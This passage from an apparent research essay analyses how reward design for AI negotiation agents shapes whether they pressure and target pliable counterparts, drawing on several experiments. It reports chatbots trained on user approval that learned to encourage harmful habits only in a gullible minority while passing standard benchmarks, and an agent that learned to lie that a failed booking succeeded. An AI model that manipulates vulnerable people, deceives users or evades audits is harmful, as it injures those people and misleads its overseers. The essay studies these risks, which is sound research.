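The high opening gains 0.75 on every pliable buyer and loses 0.25 on every firm buyer who leaves, so one pliable buyer makes up for three departures. If *q* is the share of buyers who are pliable and *h* is the share of firm buyers who leave, the high opening scores better overall when *q* exceeds *h*/(3 + *h*). The pliable share must exceed 25% if every firm buyer leaves, about 14% if half leave, and about 3% if a tenth leave.

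Under a closing reward, asking for 60 scores 1 and opening at 90 scores 1 − *h*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1. The high opening can't help, however common pliable buyers are. A mixed reward falls in between. The table gives the share of pliable buyers above which opening at 90 pays:

| Firm buyers who leave | Surplus reward | Mixed, *c* = 0.3 | Mixed, *c* = 1 | Closing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
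| All | 25% | 42% | 63% | never |
| Half | 14% | 27% | 45% | never |
| A tenth | 3% | 7% | 14% | never |

These thresholds are probably on the low side. If firm buyers refuse to pay more than 60 because they can't afford to, then 60 captures their whole zone of possible agreement and scores 1, so losing one of them costs four times as much. The threshold under the surplus reward rises to *h*/(0.75 + *h*), or 40% when half the firm buyers leave. (In money nothing has changed.)

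Pliable buyers might also hold out. If half of them refuse 90 and wait for the 60, the threshold rises from 14% to 25% in the case where half the firm buyers leave. People who deal with the same seller repeatedly would learn to wait. A practice buyer with frozen weights can't learn this, so an agent trained against one may overestimate how well high openings work.

A closing reward can still make a high opening useful if the principal limits the agent's concessions. Suppose sales must average at least 70, and firm buyers stay to hear a second price. A pliable buyer who pays 90 is 20 above the target, which offsets two firm buyers who pay 60. If at least a third of buyers are pliable, the agent can close with everyone by opening at 90 each time, without knowing in advance which buyers are pliable. If only 10% are pliable, it can close with only 30% of buyers. One more pliable buyer would then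 add three deals to its score, while one more firm buyer would add none. Under such a limit, the agent therefore has more reason to look for pliable buyers when they are rarer.

### When something gives the buyer away

If the agent can recognise pliable buyers before it names a price, it can ask them for 90 and everyone else for 60. Firm buyers don't leave because they never hear the higher price, so the surplus reward favours this strategy as long as some buyers are pliable.

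Most signs are less reliable than that. When a sign is unreliable, the share of pliable buyers among those who show it must exceed the threshold. Suppose 2% of all buyers are pliable and half the firm ones would leave after a high opening. Acting on the sign is then profitable only if it is at least about eight times as common among pliable buyers as among firm ones. If only a tenth of firm buyers would leave, the required ratio is less than two.

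The sign needn't have anything to do with weakness, and a spelling habit would do if it went with pliability often enough.

AI counterparts may give away more than people do. Hua and colleagues examined the messages their 4-billion-parameter model sent as a buyer before training. In one marketplace game, 62% of its opening messages revealed its reservation price or budget. In a game based on Craigslist listings, 53% of its messages mentioned its private target price. Training removed almost all of these disclosures. In the Craigslist game, the untrained buyer also opened at about its target and had moved a third of the way to the list price by its second offer. Those two offers would be enough for a seller to recognise it as pliable, which a stated limit alone would not show.

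### A chatbot that singled out 2% of its users

The closest demonstration of targeting is an experiment in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot. A second copy usually played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the training algorithm adjusted the chatbot, using the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

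The test of targeting used therapy-like conversations about problems such as gambling, smoking and theft. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot might keep from earlier sessions. Some users were "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. Their profiles implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users did not reward such encouragement, and their profiles implied that they made their own decisions.

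Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. They saw little sign of the effect fading at smaller shares. This is expected if the chatbot can see a sign of who is gullible. When it gives a harmful reply only to people with a gullible profile, the other 98% never rate that reply, so their ratings don't count against it.

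Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not detect this. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model, presumably because the benchmark questions came without the profiles that set off the harmful replies. A developer auditing a negotiator could miss targeting for the same reason if the test counterparts show no signs of being pliable.

Because the word "gullible" might seem to make the task too easy, Williams and colleagues tried other signs, apparently with half the users gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that calling someone gullible may make the model more careful with them, so it takes longer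 to discover what they will reward. In another version, there were no profiles and the users' messages differed only subtly. The chatbot had difficulty distinguishing the two groups after one message but did so easily after two.

In the version most like meeting a stranger, conversations with both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell the users apart only by their responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

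When half the users are gameable, those rates mean that about four in five harmful conversations involve a gameable user. If the rates stayed the same with 2% gameable users, only about 7% of harmful conversations would. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the mix, since an uncertain model has to weigh how likely each type of user is. A sign that appeared in 75% of pliable buyers and 20% of firm ones would be just under four times as common among the pliable buyers. In the pricing example with 2% pliable buyers, seeing that sign would justify a high opening price if a tenth of firm buyers leave, but not if half do.

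So the experiment found that the agent targeted users who were rare but easy to spot, and users who were common but hard to spot. It did not test users who were both rare and hard to spot, which is what a negotiator would face if its few pliable counterparts looked like everyone else.

The harmful behavior also appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Attempts to prevent it

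Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up to 75% of the data, the harmful behavior fell only slightly. But the model scored better on the benchmarks, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove the training conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from borderline cases that the filter let through.

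In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something and the booking tool always failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, but with the filter it learned to talk them out of the trip or show instead. GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag this, even though it was shown that the booking had failed and was instructed to treat hiding the error as deception.

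A filter on a negotiator's messages could have a similar effect. It might remove a mention of an invented rival bidder but leave a remark that prices like this don't last. If both get pliable buyers to pay more, training would reinforce the remark, since it gets through the filter.

### Approval and consent

A user approving a chatbot's reply differs from a counterpart agreeing to a deal, and most of the differences make the chatbot experiment weaker evidence about rewards for closing deals.

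Gameable users preferred the harmful replies and rated them higher. Nobody prefers to be pressured, so a buyer who gives in to pressure raises the agent's reward only if the agent is rewarded for better terms as well as for closing the deal.

Approval also harms the user only later, once the user has gambled away the rent. A buyer who agrees to 90 instead of 60 loses 30 immediately and can see the price, so buyers have more reason to be on their guard. This doesn't help much if the buyer doesn't know what the item is worth.

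A third difference is in how the other people in the population respond. The chatbot had a reason to be selective because harmful replies did badly with everyone who wasn't gameable. A firm buyer punishes pressure only by leaving. If firm buyers rarely leave, the agent can press everybody and gain very little from knowing who is pliable. With equal numbers of pliable and firm buyers, these are the average surplus rewards in the pricing example:

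| Firm buyers who leave | Ask everyone for 60 | Open at 90 with everyone | Ask each type for the right price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Recognising the buyers adds almost nothing to the score in the first row and adds a quarter to it in the second. An agent trained against counterparts who seldom walk out should therefore learn to press everyone. If counterparts often walk out, the agent should learn to target the pliable ones more, provided that it can recognise them and that the reward rises with better terms.

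### Three buyers and seven messages

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a trained seller could choose whom to bargain with. It had one item to sell and talked to three buyers in separate private conversations. It could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it could not send all three buyers the maximum. The seller was Qwen3-30B. A frozen copy of the same model, which the researchers had already trained to bargain hard, played the buyers.

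Buyers had low, medium or high budgets, about 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price respectively. The simulator made every buyer open at 25–30% of the list price so that the seller couldn't immediately spot the richest buyer. The seller received a surplus reward, with the list price as its upper end, plus the penalty for selling below cost.

The seller improved in three phases over 72 training steps. By step 12 it had almost stopped selling below cost. From step 12 to step 30 it learned to close. Its deal rate rose from 46% to 62%, and the average number of buyers it wrote to fell from 2.30 to 2.05. It sold at close to cost, and according to the paper it sold to whichever buyer's offer was nearest to acceptable. The richest buyer got the item about as often as chance would predict. (Chance is probably nearer a half than a third, because the poorest buyer often can't cover the cost.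 In the paper's printed example, that buyer has $17.64 for an item that cost the seller $18.75.)

In this middle phase, the agent goes to whoever is easiest to close with and doesn't ask for much, as one would expect under a closing reward. Such a reward would have given it no reason to go further. But the resemblance is only suggestive, because the seller was earning a surplus reward throughout and the account of this phase rests on averages over many conversations.

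From step 30 on, the seller began to hold out for higher prices and look for the buyer who could pay them. It wrote to more buyers again, 2.55 on average. Its share of the range between cost and list price rose to 68%, and the proportion of its deals that went to the richest buyer rose from 56% to 97% (99.5% on products it had not seen in training).

Contacting many buyers was not enough to ensure a sale to the richest one. GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting wrote to an average of 2.94 of the three buyers but sold to the richest in only 38% of its deals.

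### Money or pliability

In the last phase, the seller learned to find buyers who were able to pay, rather than pliable buyers it could press. The buyers were all the same model with the same instructions and differed only in how much money they had.

The way the seller found that buyer complicates this. In the printed example, the seller asks each of the three buyers for the full list price of $34.99 and waits to see who raises their offer. One buyer goes from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, and the seller closes with that buyer. It puts the same pressure on all three and picks the one who concedes most, which is almost the definition of a pliable buyer. With these buyers, the one who conceded most nearly always had the most to spend, so the experiment can't separate pliability from budget.

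Clara and Dev from the bicycle example would separate them. Clara has a large budget but doesn't concede, while Dev has a small budget and concedes each time. A seller that looks for concessions would drop Clara after two messages and spend the rest on Dev. If the trained seller did this even when it made less money that way, it would have learned to target pliability itself. Adding a few buyers like Clara to training would probably also teach the seller to be more patient with them, because it could then earn more by finding out how much they can pay.

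The trained seller's skill at recognising buyers also depended on the restricted openings. In another test, with five buyers, nine messages, a continuous spread of budgets and three versions of the buyer model, the researchers let the buyers open as they liked. The trained seller made 71% of its deals with the richest buyer, but that buyer made the highest opening offer in 64% of cases, so an agent that just picked the highest opener would have done nearly as well. GPT-5.1 without reasoning got 69% while writing to only 1.11 buyers on average. The trained seller still captured 77% of the surplus in closed deals, compared with 42% for the next best model, so most of its advantage in this test came from how it bargained rather than whom it chose.

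### Knowing what they want and knowing what they'll do

Cosentino and colleagues found that models work out what a partner values but don't get better deals from it. That seems hard to reconcile with a seller that finds the richest buyer almost every time. Part of the explanation is that the seller was trained on its results and those models weren't. Another part may be that getting a better deal depends on knowing something other than what the partner wants.

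In four negotiation games, Hua and colleagues separately tested whether a model could infer its counterpart's private preferences and whether it could predict the counterpart's next action. Their small model was initially 62% accurate on preferences and about 54% accurate on next actions. They trained versions of it on demonstrations in which GPT-5.2 stated a belief about the counterpart, made a move and predicted the response. Accuracy on next actions rose by about 30 points, while accuracy on preferences ended between 63% and 71%.

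Across the trained versions, the ones that predicted next actions better also negotiated better. Accuracy on preferences had little to do with results.

To decide whether to press a buyer, a seller needs to predict how far that buyer will move if the seller refuses the current offer. Knowing how much the buyer wants the item isn't enough to predict this, so a model could be good at inferring preferences and still not know which buyers are pliable enough to press.

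The evidence for this is only a correlation among a set of related models, and the same demonstrations also taught them how to bargain. But training on the full demonstrations led to an average score of 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.500 for training on the moves alone. Instructing the untrained model to write down its beliefs and predictions lowered its score from 0.454 to 0.353. An agent that can't yet predict its counterparts apparently gains nothing from being told to think about them, so the ability to recognise pliable counterparts probably has to come from training.

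### Practice partners

When an agent trains against one fixed partner, as most have, the partner's firmness largely determines how hard the agent pushes everyone.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, showed this with the same game of books, hats and balls that Lewis and colleagues had used. They trained small networks on two rewards. The selfish reward was the agent's own points, and the fair reward subtracted points for any gap between the two sides' scores. Each agent practised against one of three frozen partners: an imitator of human dialogues, which agreed to almost anything, an agent already trained on the fair reward, or one already trained on the selfish reward. The researchers then had each agent negotiate with about 100 people. These are the results for the agents with the selfish reward:

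| Practice partner | Ended without a deal | Agent's points in closed deals | Agent's points overall | Human's points overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 19.8% | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Fair agent | 24.4% | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Selfish agent | 9.7% | 6.5 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

The agents that practised on soft partners took slightly more from the people who made a deal with them than the agent that practised on a selfish partner did, but they lost more than twice as many deals. The agent with the selfish partner had learned to compromise, because a conversation that reached 20 messages without agreement scored zero. The agents' overall scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but people did noticeably better against the agent that had learned to compromise.

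Chawla and colleagues also had their agents play one another. The selfish agent trained on the imitator scored 8.7 points out of 10 against an agent with the fair reward, but averaged only 1.1 against a copy of itself. The selfish agent trained on a selfish partner scored 6.9 against the fair agent and 5.7 against the selfish agent trained on the imitator.

The first agent took eight times as much from the soft opponent as from the firm one. A simpler explanation than targeting is that it made the same demands of both. When it met its copy, the two reached a deal in only about one conversation in six, and it averaged 6.2 points in those deals. An agent that could recognise a firm opponent would have backed down more often.

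The researchers thought that an agent trained with partners of varied personalities would get the best score for itself, since it would have to work out when to extract concessions and when to make them. This set-up was the most likely to teach an agent to target pliable counterparts, but their attempt in 2023 failed because training became unstable when the partner changed. They suspect that the conversations were too short for the agent to infer which personality it was facing.

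In self-play, the agent negotiates with the current version of itself, and this partner changes over the course of training but not within any one stage. Both sides become tougher bargainers together, as they did in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery negotiations, so the agent never has a soft and a firm counterpart to compare.

Newer experiments have trained agents with varied partners, such as the three buyers with different budgets. Another example is *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), which ran a tournament of nine bargaining programs in a simulated freight market. The programs exchange only prices. Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time, and a matching procedure then pairs them. Shippers prefer the lowest price they have agreed and carriers the highest, so a carrier can agree on a price and still lose the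 job to a cheaper rival.

Two of the nine programs learned by reinforcement. One practised alone against a single opponent per episode, drawn at random from five programs. Some of these followed a set schedule of concessions, and others adjusted to the offers they received. The second practised alongside one or two rivals and earned its full reward only if it won the match. As carriers, they did as follows, with unmatched jobs counting as a margin of zero:

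| Market | Practised alone: matched | Practised alone: average margin | Practised with rivals: matched | Practised with rivals: average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 62% | $90 | 92% | $29 |
| Carriers scarce | 84% | $142 | 93% | $36 |
| Shippers scarce | 16% | $41 | 92% | $36 |

The program that practised alone held out for high prices. When shippers were scarce and could choose among many carriers, it lost five jobs out of six. But it made about $255 on each job it kept, compared with about $40 for the other program, so the two earned roughly the same on average.

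This is poor evidence about the value of practising with rivals, because the second program had a defect. The input meant to show how its other negotiations were going stayed at the same neutral value throughout training and the tournament, so the program could not learn to adjust to them. In the shipper's role, it opened by offering about 94% of the most it could pay, and its counterpart accepted at once. Two of the hand-written programs also kept steady match rates of around 90% without any training, so something other than practice with rivals may have kept the second program's rate high.

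In the training formula that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues give for the first program, the reward was higher the closer the final price was to the program's target. That makes it a kind of surplus reward, so the tournament does not test a closing reward, although they at one point describe the program's reward as depending only on closing a legal deal.

Each program's reported results are averaged over all its counterparts, so it isn't known whether practice against five different opponents taught the first program to press the softer ones harder. Breaking its offers down by opponent would show this. It would be a simple test of targeting because the opponents are fixed programs, and researchers can measure their responses to pressure directly. During practice, the first program's opponents had no one else to deal with, so it never faced a counterpart that agreed to its price and then took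 a better one elsewhere.

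## Walkaway options on both sides

A counterpart who can buy elsewhere has a limit that pressure should not change, even if the agent immediately recognises them as pliable. The agent's own walkaway option makes it easier to refuse a bad offer, which protects the principal but can also make the agent press harder.

### A cap on what the counterpart will pay

In the two-buyer example, pressure can bring the pliable buyer up to 90 and the firm buyer up to 60, a gap of 30. Suppose the pliable buyer can get the same item from another shop for 65. That buyer then has no reason to pay the agent more than 65, so the gap shrinks to 5. An alternative at 95 would leave the gap at 30, because the pliable buyer would never pay more than 90 anyway.

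The cap also limits how far the pliable buyer can subsidize the firm one. Under an average target of 70, the pliable buyer had to pay at least 80 for both sales to go through. With a shop nearby charging 65, the two buyers can average at most 62.5, and the agent can't meet the target with either of them. A closing reward then gives it nothing to gain from pressing. (A party who leaves a mediation when pressed too far is protected in much the same way.)

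The outside-option principle, a more general result from economics, predicts that an alternative has no effect on the deal unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found experimental support for this prediction in *An outside option experiment*. They criticize the habit of giving each side the value of its alternative and then splitting the remaining gain.

For example, say the item cost the seller 50 and is worth 90 to the buyer. Two equally patient bargainers with no alternatives would split the gain of 40 and settle at 70. If the buyer can also buy elsewhere, the two approaches give different prices:

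| Price elsewhere | Splitting what is left | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 65 | 70 |
| 65 | 57.5 | 65 |

A buyer who can get the item here for 70 can't credibly threaten to buy it elsewhere for 80. If the outside price is 65, the threat is credible, and the seller has to match that price but needn't beat it.

The same shop is therefore worth more to a pliable buyer than to a good bargainer. A shop charging 80 saves 10 for a buyer who would otherwise have paid 90, and nothing for one who would have bargained down to 70.

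When each side can walk away also matters. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compares markets where only the party answering an offer can leave with markets where the party who made it can also leave after a rejection. In theory, if both can leave, the responder gains nothing by threatening delay, so whoever makes the first offer gets much more. Sloof's experiment broadly confirmed this. A software agent that can drop a conversation the moment a buyer says no would have this advantage.

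Counterparts in practice negotiations may walk away less often than real buyers do. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, a counterpart walks out only over an offer worse than its limit, and only after the first few rounds. An agent that practised there would learn that pressure inside the zone of possible agreement never drives anyone away.

### Alternatives that go unused

An alternative at 65 protects only a buyer who compares the agent's price with it and is prepared to leave. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models take such advantages into account. Each of four small OpenAI models bargained with itself over a house. The seller's limit was always $225,000 and the buyer's $235,000, but the prompts varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much of a hurry it was in. A strong seller had a lot of interest from other buyers and no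 need for money, while a weak one was determined to sell during a recession. A weak buyer had small children, an impatient wife and no other house under consideration.

These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby:

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
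| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

If the models had used their leverage, strong sellers would have got more than weak ones, and strong buyers would have paid less than weak ones. This happened in only one of the eight comparisons, with GPT-4.1-mini as the buyer. With o4-mini, the seller in a recession got $8,700 more than the seller in a boom. In the basic version of the task, o4-mini claimed alternatives it didn't have in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

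The test is a little unfair to the models. The strong buyer's other houses cost about the same as this one, and by the outside-option principle, an alternative no better than the expected deal shouldn't change the price. Being in no hurry should change it, but the prompts varied both factors together. Shah and colleagues also had no human results for these six scenarios, and people don't necessarily do well at this either. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) found that their subjects underused a strong bargaining position in an experiment where one side's no-deal payoff was sometimes more than half the total.

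Newer models can use leverage to demand very large concessions. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they compared only four small ones. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A seller could spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer. The adaptation raised the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but was of no use to anyone else. The buyer then named a price, and the seller could only accept or refuse. When the researchers told buyers that the seller had already paid for the adaptation, no buyer offered more than $1,000.

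The sellers anticipated this and never adapted the product in the 864 games where the buyer could name its own price, so nobody gained the extra value. Some of those games gave the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000, but the buyer could ignore it and offer less. When the buyer had to use the option or forgo the sale, sellers adapted the product in all 288 games. People were less consistent in the laboratory experiment that Yao and colleagues adapted, where 67% of pairs invested under the weaker option, compared with 42% with no contract.

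Removing the instruction to maximize profit didn't change any of the investment rates. So current models may push a trapped counterpart down to almost nothing without any reward for closing deals. But these games stated every payoff and allowed no haggling, so they were closer to an arithmetic problem than to a negotiation over a house. The seller's weakness also came from its circumstances rather than from pliability, since any seller in that position would have had the same reason to accept $1,000.

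Models do reject bad offers when they are shown how the offer compares with no deal. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups. One copy requested a plan, another chose the plan to put to a vote, and all three had to approve it. Each copy saw what its own group would get if the plan passed and if it failed. Of the 120 plans put to a vote, 83 would have left one group worse off, and each time that group's representative voted against the plan.

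The veto prevented losses but didn't produce good deals. In one game, a failed vote would give the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, so all three groups got the fallback, and the first representative's overreach left its own group with 10 fewer points than the requested plan would have given it. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of games ending in a deal that helped everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60.

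Ali didn't train these models, but the game shows how a reward for closing deals would interact with a reliable veto. With the veto, the offer of 77, 33 and 71 would score 0 and the requested plan would score 1, so the proposer should learn to leave everyone better off. If two votes were enough, both plans could pass and score 1. In a similar game with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 plans passed under majority rule, each at one group's expense. Only two passed under a unanimity rule, and both helped everyone.

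A closing reward therefore gives a counterpart that is willing to leave unusual power, because the agent loses its entire score if the counterpart goes, but this doesn't help counterparts that stay. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' CISPO-trained seller got prices above the buyer's limit on average, even though the buyer could have avoided a loss by refusing to go that high. The judge also rated the untrained buyer as substantially more credulous than before when it faced the GRPO-trained seller. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that more capable models more reliably avoid contracts that leave them worse off, so weaker models are probably the ones that fail to walk away.

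### An agent with other customers

An agent may also have someone else to deal with. In the earlier example, the buyer's current offer gives the agent 40% of the surplus. Another round of pressure adds 15 points with a pliable buyer and 2 with a firm one, but drives away 2% of pliable buyers and 20% of firm ones. Suppose a second buyer will take the item at any time, on terms that also give the agent 40%.

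With a second buyer available, an agent rewarded for surplus earns 0.55 on average by pressing a pliable buyer and 0.42 by pressing a firm one. Both are more than the 0.40 it gets by settling, whereas without the second buyer it did better to settle with the firm one. An agent rewarded for closing no longer risks losing the sale by pressing, but it gains nothing by pressing either. A good alternative should therefore make an agent press more people, without necessarily making it more selective about whom it presses.

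The seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* trained with other buyers to turn to. It could write to one buyer while the others' bids stayed open, so switching buyers used up a message but didn't lose it a sale.

In theory, a second buyer doesn't always raise the seller's price. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller facing one buyer who values the item at *h* and another who values it at a lower amount *l*. The outside-option principle predicts a price of *h*/2 or *l*, whichever is higher, when everyone is patient. If the item costs nothing to supply and is worth 40 to one buyer and 10 to the other, the predicted price is 20, the same as without the second buyer. However, they also find equilibria at every price from 20 to 40, so the principle doesn't guarantee the higher-value buyer half the gain.

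### Teaching an agent to refuse

Most training simulations have no second customer, and a failed negotiation scores zero. A developer who judges agents by their deal rate also treats every refusal as a failure. A third of Zhang and colleagues' 1,800 test cases had no zone of possible agreement, so an agent that always refused a loss could reach a deal rate of at most 67% overall. An agent willing to take losses could score higher, so Zhang and colleagues report the cases with and without a zone separately. Only one of the thirteen models made any deals in the cases without a zone, and it did so in 0.17% of them.

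Even in the feasible cases, the deal rate is a poor guide to how much of the surplus a negotiator captures. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed deals in 99.9% of these cases and captured 52% of the surplus in them, while GLM-5.1 closed 95.1% and captured 72%. A simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer also closed 99.9% but captured only 39%. A reward for closing deals would score that program the same as Doubao and higher than all the other models.

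One remedy is a floor, which makes a deal below a certain value score worse than no deal. This stops the agent from giving everything away, but it can also create a reason to press. Say a buyer's current offer gives the agent 35% of the surplus and there is time for one more round, with the same effects of pressure as before. The table shows average scores with and without a floor at 40%:

| Reward | Don't press | Press a pliable buyer | Press a firm buyer |
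|---|---|---|---|
| Closing reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Closing reward with floor | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Surplus reward | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Surplus reward with floor | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

Without the floor, the closing reward favors accepting both buyers' offers. The floor forces the agent to refuse 35%, and only the pliable buyer can be pushed past 40%. The floor also raises the gain from pressing that buyer under the surplus reward from 0.14 to 0.49.

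*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous 2026 manuscript submitted to the language-processing conference EMNLP, tests a floor of this kind. Its agent started as Qwen3-30B and trained against a frozen copy of that model on two price-bargaining tasks and two tasks in which the parties divide several items. On the item tasks, a deal worth at least 40% of the maximum points scored its fraction of the maximum, a deal below 40% scored −0.5, and no deal scored 0. On the price tasks, the agent got the ordinary surplus reward. A second agent was trained identically but without the floor.

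The manuscript calls this reward BATNA-aware, which is a little misleading. The agent had no alternative deal and got no points from a failed negotiation, so its real walkaway option was worth zero. The reward trained it to act as if that option were worth 40% of the maximum.

The agents differed most clearly in the game of books, hats and balls that Lewis and colleagues had introduced. The agent trained with the floor reached a deal in 78% of negotiations, and those deals averaged 0.70 of maximum value. The other agent reached a deal in 90%, with an average of 0.55. When failed negotiations are counted as zero, the averages are 0.55 and 0.50, so refusing more deals led to a slightly better overall result. In the other item task, with camping supplies, both agents averaged 0.58 and had almost the same deal rate.

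The agent trained with the floor also bargained harder on the price tasks, where the floor didn't apply. By the end of training, it opened at about 30% of its budget, compared with 45% for the other agent and 89% for the untrained model. On one price task it captured 0.80 of the surplus, compared with 0.47 for the other agent, and that task accounts for more than half of its overall advantage. The manuscript suggests that a tolerance for failed deals carried over from the item tasks, but also notes that the mixed training may simply have given the agent a richer signal. Each reward had only one training run, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

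On the price tasks, the seller loses whatever the buyer gains. The item tasks are harder to judge, because a better split can help both sides. In the books game, 50% of the agent's deals were efficient when it was trained with the floor, up from 29% without it. A deal is efficient if neither side could have gained without hurting the other. Some of the extra points earned by the agent trained with the floor may therefore have come from better trades. The manuscript doesn't report what that agent's counterparts earned.

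The agent learned to hold out more than to walk away. Against GPT-5.4, it walked away from at most 4% of negotiations on any task, and most of its other failures were loops in which it kept proposing the same terms. Its opening bids to GPT-5.4, the firmer seller, were as low as its bids to the practice partner, and on the price task where it had captured 0.80 of the surplus, its share fell to 0.01. The agent seems to press every counterpart equally hard, as one would expect after practice with a single partner.

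### A floor that rises for weak opponents

The manuscript proposes, as a possible improvement, a threshold "increasing against weak opponents" and falling when the agent needs to concede to avoid a deadlock. This would reward the agent for targeting weak counterparts. Suppose the threshold is 60% of the surplus with a weak counterpart and 30% with a firm one. A deal that gives the agent half the surplus then scores 0.5 if the counterpart is firm and −0.5 if the counterpart is weak. The agent scores a full point less for offering a weak counterpart the same deal as a firm one, so it has to find out which it is facing and press the weak one for more.

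The same would be true under a closing reward, even though that reward does not increase for terms above the floor. The agent would need 60% from one counterpart and 30% from the other to earn the same score of 1.

"Weak" could mean having poor alternatives here, rather than being pliable. The manuscript proposes basing the threshold on the Nash bargaining solution, which in a simple price negotiation gives each side the value of its alternative plus half the remaining gain. A counterpart with poor alternatives would then face a higher threshold, however firmly it bargained. Binmore and colleagues criticized this approach because it lets an alternative affect the price even when nobody would use it. But the manuscript also suggests adapting the threshold to the opponent's behavior, and a developer who did that would probably be measuring how readily the opponent concedes.

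### What leaving should pay

The agent's score has to depend on whether the deal was worth refusing. A fixed reward for leaving does little by itself. If every failed negotiation scores 0.3 and every deal scores 1, the agent does better to accept even the worst possible deal. If leaving scores more than 1, the agent has no reason to negotiate at all.

Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals worse than the principal's limit, after loss-making deals in their training scored no lower on surplus than sensible refusals. Adding this penalty to a closing reward answers most of the argument, because the agent can still sell to both buyers in the example at 55 and has no reason to push anyone past the seller's cost of 50.

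That still leaves buyers whose own limit is below 50. If the agent can push such a buyer into overpaying, it scores 1 for the sale and 0 for leaving. A developer who runs the simulation knows both limits, and could give the agent the full score of 1 for leaving whenever no price suits both sides, and 0 for any deal beyond the counterpart's limit. The agent would then gain nothing by exploiting buyers who fail to walk away.

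Few principals will be happy with an agent that will sell at cost. If a principal raises the floor to 70 to get more from each sale, it loses the firm buyer, and the pliable buyer has to pay at least 70 instead of 55. This shifts most of the cost of the agent's soft bargaining from the principal to the pliable buyer. But if that buyer knows about the shop charging 65, the principal loses both sales.

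## How reward normalization changes what is learned

Training algorithms usually rescale rewards before learning from them. One common rescaling can turn a negligible interest in better terms into a strong one, mainly with counterparts who always agree. "Normalization" can refer to at least four operations:

| Operation | Effect on the score | Does it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the available surplus | A $15 gain scores 0.25 if $60 was available | Sometimes |
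| Subtract a baseline | Each run scores its distance from an average | No |
| Divide by the spread within a group of runs | Small differences count for more if the runs scored alike | Not with a closing reward alone, but it can with a mixed reward |
| Penalize unequal terms | The agent loses points for treating similar counterparts differently | Yes |

The third answer depends on the agent being able to treat each counterpart separately. If it can't, giving some counterparts more weight can change which compromise is best, even when the reward is for closing deals.

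### The GRPO formula

GRPO combines the second and third operations. Attempt *i* in a group of attempts at the same task gets the score

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *R̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This score, called the advantage, replaces *R* − *μ* in the REINFORCE rule. The calculations below use groups of eight attempts and *ε* = 0.0001, as Bergemann and colleagues did, and assume that all attempts in a group face the same counterpart.

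*R̄* is then a separate baseline for each counterpart. Subtracting it means the agent no longer scores higher on average with pliable counterparts, but the incentive for targeting remains because the differences between the agent's options are unchanged. In the earlier example with a surplus reward, settling with a pliable buyer scores 0.40 and pressing scores 0.54. If the agent presses half the time, the baseline is 0.47, so settling scores −0.07 and pressing scores +0.07, which is the same 0.14 difference as before.

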